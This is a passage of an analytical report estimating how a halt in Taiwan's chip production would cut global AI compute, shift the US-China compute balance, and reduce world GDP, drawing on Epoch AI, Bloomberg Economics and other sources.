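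The calculation assumes that old chips keep working, which seems reasonable for a year or two because companies still use much older hardware. IFP cites Nvidia executives who said in February 2026 that much of the six-year-old Ampere range had sold out in the cloud, and Google executives who said their eight-year-old chips were fully in use. Some chips would still fail, and operators would struggle to replace them.

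It also assumes that chips are what limits growth. If data centres were short of electricity, some of the lost chips would have gone unused anyway. *TSMC Risk*, an analysis by the technology newsletter Stratechery, reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, asked his customers' customers about this, and they told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". They had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier.

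That assumption may not hold in a war, because companies would have less money for data centres in a deep recession. Bloomberg Economics estimates, in an article Insurance Journal republished, that a US-China war would cause a loss of about $10.6 trillion in the first year. AI companies would then buy fewer chips even if they could get them, so the halt itself would account for less of the shortfall.

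The H100 equivalent is another source of error, because it measures only arithmetic. Epoch also has an index of how well chips run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that growth rate, the formula shows a 90% loss leaving 30% of the expected capacity, compared with 45% for arithmetic alone. New chips have improved most at the work AI companies increasingly need, so losing a year of them would reduce useful capacity more than the standard count implies.

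Finally, the calculation treats the loss as immediate. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships. If TSMC could start no new wafers but could finish and ship those already in progress, deliveries would continue for almost four months. Around a fifth of the year's additions would arrive in that time. A 90% loss would become a loss of about 70%, and the final stock would be 57% of the size expected at current growth rates. A blockade that closed Taiwan's ports and airports, one of the most likely kinds of halt, would prevent these deliveries by trapping the unfinished chips on the island.

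Stocks of finished AI chips would help very little. Even if Nvidia had kept all of the roughly 950,000 H200s it had in stock by early 2026, they would equal only about nine days of additions in the Stanford example.

Companies that sell other products may have larger reserves. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, describes a confidential report that the American chip industry's trade association commissioned from McKinsey in 2022. The report found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down. That was before the AI boom, and a cloud company could not keep expanding on the kind of reserve that keeps a phone company in business for several months.

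### Packaging is harder to replace than logic

The 90% and 62% figures are both shares of logic chip production. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and whichever of the three is scarcest limits output.

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, laptops and other products. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* defines advanced logic here as the 3- to 5-nanometre processes.

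The world produced about 3.2 million to 3.5 million of these wafers for chips that shipped in 2025, so AI chips used around 400,000. TSMC made about 90% of the total, which leaves roughly 330,000 wafers from other companies. If those companies had made only AI chips, they could in theory have supplied about four-fifths of the wafers AI designers needed. It would therefore still be physically possible to produce enough AI logic without Taiwan, provided that government action or very high prices displaced phone chips.

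In practice, far fewer of those wafers would become AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips for TSMC's processes, and rivals' production lines may produce more defects. The phone capacity available to divert is also shrinking each year. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI would take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Those shares cover only one process generation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12%, but AI is clearly becoming a major user of advanced logic.

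There is no comparable reserve of advanced packaging capacity, because AI chips already use almost all of it. TSMC has advanced packaging plants in six places across Taiwan, according to 赵's article *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and customers have booked its CoWoS lines into 2027. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, but still could not meet demand.

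Some packaging would continue during a halt. Amkor, an American company with a licence to use TSMC's CoWoS technology, has handled most of the packaging of H200s for China, though its capacity is not public. Nvidia was considering Intel's rival technology, EMIB, for a generation of chips due in 2028. In March 2026, IFP wrote that mass production of chips using EMIB was "not yet reality".

A company can't simply move a chip from one packaging line to another. Even TSMC's versions of CoWoS differ: the H200 sits on a single large slice of silicon, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips sit on an organic layer with small silicon bridges inside it. The two versions share the equipment for cutting and bonding chips but need different processes to make the layer underneath. Intel's method differs further, so to use it Nvidia would have to redesign and test the package before production could begin.

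High-bandwidth memory would probably be the least scarce of the three inputs. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, and they would soon have far more than the surviving packaging lines could use. The halt would still reduce memory supply, because SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest stacks and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan.

A halt may cut the supply of AI chips by more than 90%, because the 10% of high-end logic made outside Taiwan would be of little use if nobody could package it.

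### What Arizona, Samsung and Intel could make

TSMC's factory in Arizona is the best substitute for its Taiwanese plants because it already makes logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia would not need a new design. The factory also makes phone chips for Apple on a closely related process, and TSMC could switch lines between the two processes by changing settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main machines.

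The Apple orders give a rough idea of how much AI logic Arizona could produce. The factory supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip is 100 square millimetres, which is typical of a phone processor, a year's supply uses 10 billion square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia's B200 has two dies, each about the size of the H100's, so the same area would be enough for about 6 million B200s.

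The real number would be much lower, because large dies leave more unused space at the wafer's edge and are more likely to contain a defect. If half the silicon were wasted, Arizona could make the logic dies for about 3 million B200s, equivalent to nearly 7 million H100s. That is about 17% of the compute added in a year in the Stanford example. Some of Apple's chips may be smaller than 100 square millimetres, which would reduce the estimate further.

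Those 3 million processors would still need packaging. Nvidia's first American-made AI chip, which Jensen Huang celebrated at the Arizona factory in October 2025, had to be sent to Taiwan for this step. TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor and plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but by mid-2026 it had only applied for a permit to build the first. Taiwan's government approved a $20 billion transfer to TSMC's American subsidiary for a chip factory and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Until the packaging plants open, Arizona reduces the world's dependence on Taiwan more for phone chips than for AI chips.

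TSMC is expanding quickly in Arizona. In July 2026 it committed another $100 billion, raising its planned American investment to $265 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). The full plan includes between six and more than ten chip factories, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). Most of these factories are years from producing chips. The table combines dates from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

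| Arizona factory | Status |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits |
| Second | Due to receive machines in late 2026 and to make 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Due to receive machines in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no public date for production |

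Samsung and Intel have advanced factories outside Taiwan, but moving an existing design to them would be slow. Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. In an emergency, a team might accept a slower chip and more defects to save time, but it would still have to rework the layout, make new masks and wait months for the first wafers. Customers that already had products at Samsung or Intel could expand much sooner. Tesla, for example, agreed in July 2025 to have chips made at Samsung's new factory in Texas.

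Few large customers have prepared a second supplier in this way. Mickle reports that in July 2023 the heads of the CIA and American national intelligence gave the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm a classified briefing about China and Taiwan. The companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips afterwards. Executives told him that those chips cost over 25% more, and the ones from TSMC were also a generation behind. Another reason, according to Bill Wiseman of McKinsey, is that each company expects its competitors to suffer equally if Taiwan is lost. A second supplier raises a company's costs every year and helps only in a disaster that may never happen.

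Government pressure has changed this somewhat. Nvidia has committed to buying chips from Arizona and has invested $5 billion in Intel. But SEMI expected the United States to have only 10% of the world's chip production in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building factories too.

### How long it would take to build new factories

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to Wei. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to production that year and only a little in 2027, with the main increase coming in 2028 and 2029. A government that started building factories on the first day of a halt would probably face a similar delay.

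Long halts do much more damage because production would have grown each year. If the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, losing 90% of production would leave 45% of the expected stock after one year, 23% after two and 15% after three. These figures assume that the surviving tenth of production grows as fast as the lost part would have, and the shortfall would be larger if it grew more slowly. Chip production might not have kept growing so quickly for three more years, though, in which case the shortfall would be smaller.

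Published guesses about recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Twenty months is less time than TSMC itself needs to build a factory, so that estimate seems plausible only for rivals that already have buildings, machines and suitable designs. A 15-year setback would require losing much more than Taiwan's factories, since ASML and the other equipment makers are elsewhere and could send new machines to Arizona, Texas or South Korea.

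Expertise would be harder to move than machines. TSMC's advantage depends heavily on its engineers, and most of them live in Taiwan. Recovery would be far quicker if they could leave.

The world's spare capacity when a halt begins depends on investment decisions made years earlier. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies were starting to spend heavily, and rose 37% in 2025, to $41 billion. Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is rational, because a foundry has to pay for its factories whether or not customers fill them. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said he was "very nervous" about the 2026 budget and that careless investment would be "a big disaster".

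Stratechery also says that customers are more likely to support Samsung or Intel to get more chips than to protect themselves against a war. This seems right, because today's shortage already costs cloud companies revenue, while a war may never happen. But the resulting factories would offer little protection at first. In a shortage, customers fill a new factory as soon as it opens, so replacing lost Taiwanese chips there would mean taking capacity from other customers. The benefit would come from having more factories, engineers and tested designs outside Taiwan.

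### The United States would lose more chips, but keep its lead for years

Epoch AI's study of customs records found that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are, but ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

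If the stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in 2026 from Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year. If their shares stayed the same, the United States would have about 37 million and China about 5 million. Another year of growth at that rate would add 60 million in the United States and 8 million in China.

In a complete halt, the United States would lose all 60 million, leaving it with 38% of the compute it expected. China would lose the Taiwanese chips it buys, smuggles or gets inside foreign servers, but Huawei would still add roughly 1 million H100 equivalents a year from Chinese factories. That would leave China with about 46% of the compute it expected. The two countries would lose similar shares of their expected compute, although the United States would lose far more chips.

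The American lead over China in AI compute would shrink slowly, from about seven to one before the halt to six to one after a year and between four and five to one after three. These numbers are rough. Tighter export controls may already have reduced China's share of new chips, in which case a halt would reduce its supply by less. But Huawei's output is so small compared with the American stock of installed chips that no reasonable change in the assumed shares would put China ahead within a year or two.

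The forum post reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Its author suggests the United States might keep much of its advantage because China also depends on Taiwan and Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China during a conflict. Washington could also cut off Chinese companies' access to the data centres they rent abroad, which would immediately reduce their compute. The author is unsure about this and wants someone to model how fast the two countries could expand production.

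China's own production would be at some risk. SMIC needs spare parts and chemicals from abroad, and foreign governments might cut these off in a war. Huawei may also still depend on TSMC for some server processors and networking chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the exposure of China's whole economy, not just AI, to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

High-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers Huawei's main constraint, could change the calculation most. A halt in Taiwan would leave South Korean memory makers with large amounts of it that Nvidia could no longer use. They could switch some production lines to ordinary memory, but the stacks already made would be very attractive to Chinese buyers and smugglers.

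A surplus like that would make Epoch's extreme smuggling scenario for 2028 less implausible. In that scenario, Huawei produces about 11 million H100 equivalents in the year. At that rate, China would need about three years to match the 37 million in the United States, and by then new American factories might be producing too. Enforcing the controls on memory would therefore matter even more during a halt than it does now.

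In either country, the leading AI developers could keep expanding for a while by taking compute from other users. Much of the world's AI compute serves companies other than these developers, according to Epoch, and OpenAI could outbid a smaller business for cloud servers. Rental prices would rise steeply. The median hourly price of an H200 chip rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025, even though the world's stock of compute tripled that year. Cloud companies that own their chips would gain from higher prices, while developers that rent would have to pay more or settle for smaller models.

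### A full halt, an AI-chip embargo and a partial cut

An embargo on AI chips alone could reduce AI compute as much as a complete halt if it covered all the main buyers. TSMC would lose the orders that used about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but it could offer that capacity to makers of phones and laptops. A full halt would also stop production of chips for those devices.

The effects of a partial cut depend on which factories stop. If TSMC had lost a quarter of its advanced wafer production in 2025, it could have protected its AI customers by making fewer phone chips. Losing a quarter of its packaging would have reduced AI chip production by nearly a quarter, because almost no other products used those lines. Wafer cuts will become more harmful to AI as AI chips take a larger share of wafers. With 86% of 3-nanometre output going to AI in 2027, a cut of more than 14% in that output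 would affect AI chips even if every other customer got nothing.

The table applies the formula at the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| Interruption lasting one year | New AI compute lost | AI compute compared with expectations | Other advanced chips |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Full halt | 90–100% | 38–45% | Most production stops |
| Embargo on AI chips, with all main buyers taking part | 90–100% | 38–45% | Production continues and could increase |
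| Loss of a quarter of packaging | About 25% | About 85% | Little change |
| Loss of a quarter of logic wafers | From almost none to 25%, depending on which customers TSMC favours | 85–100% | Phones and computers probably lose most |

An embargo by the United States alone would have a smaller effect on the world's total AI compute. If it banned only imports, American companies could put some of the chips in data centres abroad and use them remotely. They could not quickly place all the chips abroad, because other countries would need enough buildings and electricity for them.

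Recovery would also be much faster after an embargo than after a war. TSMC would still have its machines and engineers, so it could deliver new AI chips about 16 weeks after restarting production. If it had kept making and storing chips during the embargo, it could ship them as soon as the ban ended. TSMC would have little reason to do that without a guaranteed buyer, since AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

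## What would a halt in Taiwanese production cost the world economy?

According to a February 2026 model by Bloomberg Economics, a year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan would reduce world GDP by 5.3% in the first year, and a war between the United States and China over the island would reduce it by 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion. The harm would extend beyond AI developers, because phones, cars and many other machines also need Taiwanese chips.

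Other estimates vary widely. One puts the world's loss from a blockade at 2.8%, while another puts the loss for the United States alone at 11%. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about what a factory does when it can't get a cheap but essential part.

### How the Bloomberg model works

The model starts with the chip supply the world would lose without Taiwan, which accounts for 62% of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones.

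It then assumes that production falls in proportion to chip supply, so if phone makers get 60% fewer chips, they make 60% fewer phones. Supply chain specialists use the term "golden screw" for a component that production can't continue without, however little it costs.

The next step is to follow the damage to other industries, using tables that record how much each industry buys from the others. A carmaker that builds fewer cars, for example, buys less steel. Bloomberg Economics adds barriers to trade and a shock to financial markets, with these assumptions:

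| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
| Output of cars, home electronics and other goods with older chips | Down 30% | Down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | Stops completely |
| Trade between China and US allies | 25% tariffs | 50% tariffs |
| Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia | Not disrupted | Lose capacity |
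| Rise in the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices | Two standard deviations | Five standard deviations |

The shortages are worse in a war because China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for older types. Keeping those chips at home helps Chinese manufacturers, but their output still falls by 30%.

An industry could lose money from both a chip shortage and a drop in export orders. The model counts only the larger loss, which makes sense because a factory without chips couldn't have filled the orders anyway.

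The financial shock in the war scenario is about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That seems mild for a war between the two largest economies, since the VIX rose more than twice as high in the panics of 2008 and 2020.

| Loss of GDP in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---:|---:|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |

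The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, not a result of the model. In a war, South Korea would lose 23% and Japan 14.7%, since both are close to the fighting and make a lot of electronics.

Bloomberg Economics has changed some of these figures considerably. Its January 2024 version, which The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* sets out with the method, put China's loss in a war at 16.7%. The estimate was 11% two years later, and *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, June 2026) implies about 7%. The American loss stayed at roughly 6% to 7%, while the world's loss fell from 10.2% to 9.6% and then to "more than 8 percent". The world total therefore looks fairly stable, but the split between countries depends heavily on assumptions such as whether China keeps its own chips.

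### A rough check

Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's economic output, or almost $6 trillion a year. (This happens to match the estimated loss from a blockade.) If their output falls by 30% to 60%, the direct loss is:

5.3% × 30% ≈ 1.6% of world GDP

5.3% × 60% ≈ 3.2% of world GDP

The rest of the 5.3% has to come from suppliers, trade barriers and financial markets. That is plausible, because most of the price of a car or phone pays for parts, materials and services that the final manufacturer buys.

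An extreme version of the war scenario, in which all production that uses chips stops, gives a rough idea of how large these spillovers are. The world's loss would exceed 15%, at least 5.4 percentage points more than in the main version. If China has 30% of the industries concerned, the main version removes about 58% of their output, and the extreme version also removes the remaining 42%, worth 2.2% of world GDP. Each dollar of output lost in these industries would then cost the world about $2.40 in total. Applying that ratio to the blockade gives a loss of 3.8% to 7.6%, so Bloomberg's 5.3% is consistent with its own assumptions.

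Those assumptions leave out stockpiles. In a year-long halt, the shortage is the share of annual supply lost, minus 1/52 for each week of supply in stock.

| Chips in stock at the start | Shortage of older chips | Shortage of advanced chips | Direct loss of world GDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 60% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Four weeks' supply | 22% | 52% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Three months' supply | 5% | 35% | 0.3–1.9% |

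Chip stockpiles matter much more in a short crisis. A three-month halt would remove about four weeks' supply of older chips and eight weeks' supply of advanced ones. Four weeks of stock would cover all of the shortage of older chips and half the shortage of advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to last well under a year, although idled factories could need months to resume exports.

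Stockpiles help only if companies hold the right chips. A carmaker with a year's supply of one chip and none of another still can't finish a car. Bloomberg Economics expects stockpiles to run out within weeks, while the chip industry's confidential 2022 report estimated that many large American technology companies could last several months.

Substitutes would also reduce the loss. If other factories replaced a fifth of the missing chips, the direct loss would fall to between 1.3% and 2.5%. Some industries have better alternatives than others. Bloomberg's industry analysts expect a war to reduce smartphone sales by as much as 80% but personal computer revenue by only 30% to 40%, because Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors and makes many of them itself.

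The effect on car production is harder to predict because it depends on how the missing chips are spread across models. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers need. Production might fall by 18% if all the missing chips belonged in the same few models, but it could stop entirely if every car needed at least one of them. The assumption that output falls in line with chip supply is therefore a middle case.

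During the 2021 chip shortage, European car production fell by around 13%, and Italy's by more than 25%, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. Carmakers could still get most of the chips they needed that year, so the 30% fall in the blockade scenario doesn't seem excessive.

### Why other estimates differ

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, finds "well over" $2 trillion of economic activity at risk in a blockade. People often quote this next to Bloomberg's figures, but Rhodium says explicitly that it is not an estimate of lost GDP. It has three main parts:

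- $1.6 trillion is the annual revenue of companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumes that the revenue at risk is proportional to the share of chips an industry gets from TSMC. If TSMC makes 70% of smartphone chips, 70% of smartphone revenue is at risk.
- $565 billion is Taiwan's trade with the world, leaving out electronics and cars to avoid counting them twice.
- $270 billion is Chinese trade that would stop because banks became less willing to finance it, as happened in the global financial crisis.

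Revenue overstates a company's contribution to GDP because it includes the cost of everything the company buys from others. Rhodium also leaves out sanctions, military escalation and the damage to industries further down the supply chain, such as delivery and ride-hailing. These omissions make its estimate too low, but they don't necessarily offset the overstatement from using revenue.

Walters, writing for the Hudson Institute, says a disruption could affect $1.6 trillion of America's annual GDP, or about 8%. Rhodium gives the same figure for revenue worldwide. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful with the American figure.

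The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. The estimate, published on the institute's website Vision of Humanity (2023), covers only trade. It assumes that countries lose 40% of their trade with Taiwan and 15% to 20% of their trade with China, and that a fall in trade worth 1% of a country's GDP reduces its output by 1.25%.

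The method is simple enough to reproduce for Taiwan, whose trade equals 79% of its GDP:

79% × 40% × 1.25 ≈ 40% of GDP

That is more than three times the 12.5% Bloomberg gives for Taiwan in a blockade. Bloomberg's figure looks low for an island that produces only 12% of its energy and would go a year without normal imports.

The institute estimates a loss of just under 1% for the United States, compared with Bloomberg's 3.2%. Its method treats a dollar of chips like a dollar of furniture, so it misses the factories that would stop for lack of a part. The ratio of 1.25 is also uncertain, because the studies behind it give values from 0.5 to 2, which would put the world's loss between 1.1% and 4.5%. Those studies mostly concern how trade makes countries richer over time, and a sudden shortage could have quite different effects.

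The American chip industry's trade association has produced both a low estimate and a very high one. It publicly estimates that a year without Taiwanese chips would cost Taiwanese chip companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion (Taipei Times, 2021). This counts only those companies' lost sales and leaves out the effects on suppliers, workers' spending and financial markets.

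According to Mickle, the association's confidential 2022 McKinsey report estimated that a halt would cut American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. The American figure is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade. Because the method isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether McKinsey assumed a longer halt, fewer substitutes or larger spillovers. The report also says that Taiwan "enabled" about $10 trillion of world GDP, but this figure measures all economic activity that involves Taiwanese chips, much of which would continue without them.

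| Estimate | What stops | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | Taiwan's chip exports, for a year | World GDP down 5.3% | Chips, trade barriers and financial markets |
| Vision of Humanity | 40% of trade with Taiwan and some of China's | World GDP down 2.8% | Trade only |
| Rhodium Group | All of Taiwan's trade | Over $2 trillion at risk | Company revenue and trade |
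| Trade association, 2021 | Taiwan's chips, for a year | Up to $500 billion | Electronics makers' losses |
| Trade association, 2022 | Taiwan's chips | US GDP down 11%, China's down 16% | Unpublished |

Most of these studies barely cover poorer countries. Beardsley, Park and Wei (2024), in *Second Order Impacts of Aggression Toward Taiwan*, used past relationships between national economies to estimate how six crises would spread. They found that a blockade could reduce GDP by 4.5% to 9% in Moldova, North Macedonia, Albania and Belarus, which buy few advanced chips but depend on trade with China and rich countries. No past crisis closely resembles the loss of Taiwan, so these figures are probably less reliable than their precision suggests.

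### Do chips become expensive or disappear?

The most important disagreement is between models in which the missing chips halt production and models in which they only become more expensive.

Suppose a $30,000 car needs a chip that normally costs 50 cents. In an ordinary economic model, a shortage might raise the chip's price to $5, adding less than 0.02% to the price of the car, and another factory would make more chips. In the golden screw model, the chip isn't available at any price, and the manufacturer loses the $30,000 sale. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) argues that ordinary models can miss most of the short-run damage because they leave out the time it takes to build new production or redirect what exists.

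Estimates that rely on prices tend to be much lower. ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper in which a major disruption raises the price of logic chips in America by up to 59%. A tariff can have a similar effect on prices, and ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) calculates that a 50% tariff on chips would reduce American growth by 0.40 percentage points in the first year, one-eighth of the loss Bloomberg estimates for the United States in a blockade.

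The golden screw model is the better guide to the first year, because other countries can't build new chip factories in that time. The price model becomes more useful later, once companies have redesigned their products and other countries have expanded production. Its low estimates are also reasonable if Taiwan keeps making chips and governments only tax them.

### If Taiwan's customers stopped buying

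All the estimates of a blockade or war assume that China cuts off the chips. If the United States and its allies refused to buy them instead, the factories that need chips would have the same shortage, and so would those factories' suppliers.

An embargo by customers would not involve the trade barriers in Bloomberg's model, which represent a conflict with China. It would also avoid the shipping losses in Bloomberg's war scenario, because the Taiwan Strait would stay open. About $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Financial markets might also be calmer if investors thought the embargo would end in a deal, but investors could just as easily panic at governments' willingness to harm their own economies.

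Bloomberg Economics says that the chip shortage would cause most of the 5.3% loss in world GDP from a blockade. An embargo on all Taiwanese chips by all the main buyers might therefore cost the world roughly 3% to 5% of GDP in a year. Taiwan could still import fuel and sell other goods, so it would suffer less than in a blockade.

In practice, the loss would depend on how strict the embargo was:

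- China receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision of Humanity, and puts many of them into products for customers abroad. An American ban on chips alone would miss those products. A ban that included phones and computers assembled in China would cost American consumers far more.
- Countries that didn't join could buy the chips that others refused. Their factories would gain business, so the world would lose less and the members of the embargo would bear more of the cost.
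- Governments could exempt urgent needs. Leonard mentions pacemakers and insulin pumps among the goods that a war would make scarce. Each exemption would make the embargo cheaper but also reduce the pressure on Taiwan.

The shortage would also affect allies unequally. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered a 50% cut in Taiwan's chip exports and were confident that their economies would cope. Participants representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on US military support. A European government asked to join an embargo would want a firm promise about who would get the exempted chips.

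### If only AI chips stopped

An embargo on AI chips would cost the wider economy much less than a full halt, even though it could reduce the growth of AI compute by as much. Carmakers and phone makers could keep producing, and the main loss would be spending on new data centres.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at around $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. That is nearly 0.8% of world GDP. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so if other countries spend in proportion to theirs, the world total is about 1% of world GDP. This is a rough ceiling on the direct loss, because some of the money goes on buildings, network equipment and ordinary servers that don't need AI chips. Suppliers' losses don't need to be added, because the price of a finished data centre already includes their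 work.

Much of the loss would fall outside the United States. About 75% of what American companies spend on data centres goes on imports. When a company imports a $400,000 server, investment and imports both rise by $400,000. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so the purchase adds almost nothing to American output. If all this spending stopped, the direct loss to US GDP would be the other 25%, about $210 billion or 0.6%.

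Taiwan would suffer most relative to its size. AmCham Taiwan's *Macroeconomic Brief* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the government raised its growth forecast for the year from 3.54% to 7.71%, mainly because of demand for AI hardware. Losing those sales could easily push the island into recession. South Korea would lose sales of high-bandwidth memory.

American companies would still lose a lot of income that the import figures don't include. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia alone makes a net profit of about $260 billion a year, nearly 0.8% of US GDP. Most of that profit comes from chips made in Taiwan.

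### How far the American economy depends on AI

AI seems to dominate recent figures for American investment. In the government's first estimate, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much this spending adds to growth, largely because some subtract imports and others don't.

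Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent U.S. growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). In the revised figures for the third quarter, however, the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026). Slok's figure shows how large the spending is, but Chinn's finding is a better guide to how much American output would directly disappear without it.

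Furman went beyond this accounting and used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, to simulate an economy in which data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Compared with that scenario, the extra spending, 1.3% of GDP by late 2026, had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the boom in AI share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, raised the estimate to 0.6%.

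If both booms reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman says this would not resemble a recession. Capital Economics, a research firm, similarly estimates that an AI pullback would lower American growth by 0.3 points, and expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)).

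A halt in Taiwan would probably do more damage than either estimate suggests, for three reasons.

Spending could fall further than in Furman's simulation, which returns data centre investment to its old trend. Without Taiwanese chips, companies would struggle to invest even that much. Stopping all $840 billion of investment would remove almost twice as much spending as the simulation does.

The Federal Reserve would also have less freedom to help. When AI investment falls because companies lose interest in it, the Fed can cut interest rates, and data-centre builders can move to other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites reports that other businesses can't find construction workers, so there is probably a backlog of these projects. This adjustment could also happen after an embargo on AI chips alone. In a full halt, shortages of phones, cars and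 computers would push up prices, and the Fed might have to keep rates high during a recession.

Share prices could also fall much further. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026. If they lost half their value, and households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost (a common rule of thumb), American consumer spending would fall by up to $210 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. Foreigners own some of the shares, so the drop would be smaller. But a crash on that scale could also hurt lenders and make it harder for healthy companies to borrow, which this estimate does not include.

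Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that its model may understate this danger. The model uses trade data from 2022, before most of the AI boom, and a financial shock that does not specifically account for AI shares. Adding Furman's half a percentage point to Bloomberg's 3.2% would put the American loss from a blockade at about 3.7%, and a severe crash could make it considerably higher.

A crash would also hurt the rest of the world. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimates that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4% relative to its forecast. In July the IMF described AI investment as a cushion against the effects of war in the Middle East (Asoodani, *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*, 2026). A halt in Taiwanese production would remove that cushion.

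### Other gaps in the models

Bloomberg's war scenario leaves out Chinese bans on rare earth and magnet exports, which would almost certainly follow and would be much stricter than the controls that disrupted carmakers in 2025. The scenario also assumes that the fighting stays within the Asia-Pacific region and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

Nearly all the headline figures cover only one year. If a war destroyed the factories, many of the losses would continue while other countries built replacements. The Institute for Economics and Peace cites an estimate that replacing Taiwan's production would take three years and $350 billion. Governments would have good reason to pay that, since it is much less than a single year's losses, but spending more can't do much to speed up the work.

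The models also leave out what AI would have added to the economy with the missing chips. Furman excludes AI's productivity gains, which he considers small and debatable so far. The IMF thinks they could raise world output by 0.3% in 2026. If AI begins to speed up research and replace large amounts of human work, a year's delay could cost more than all the lost sales of phones and cars.

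## What would become of Taiwan's chip factories under Beijing's control?

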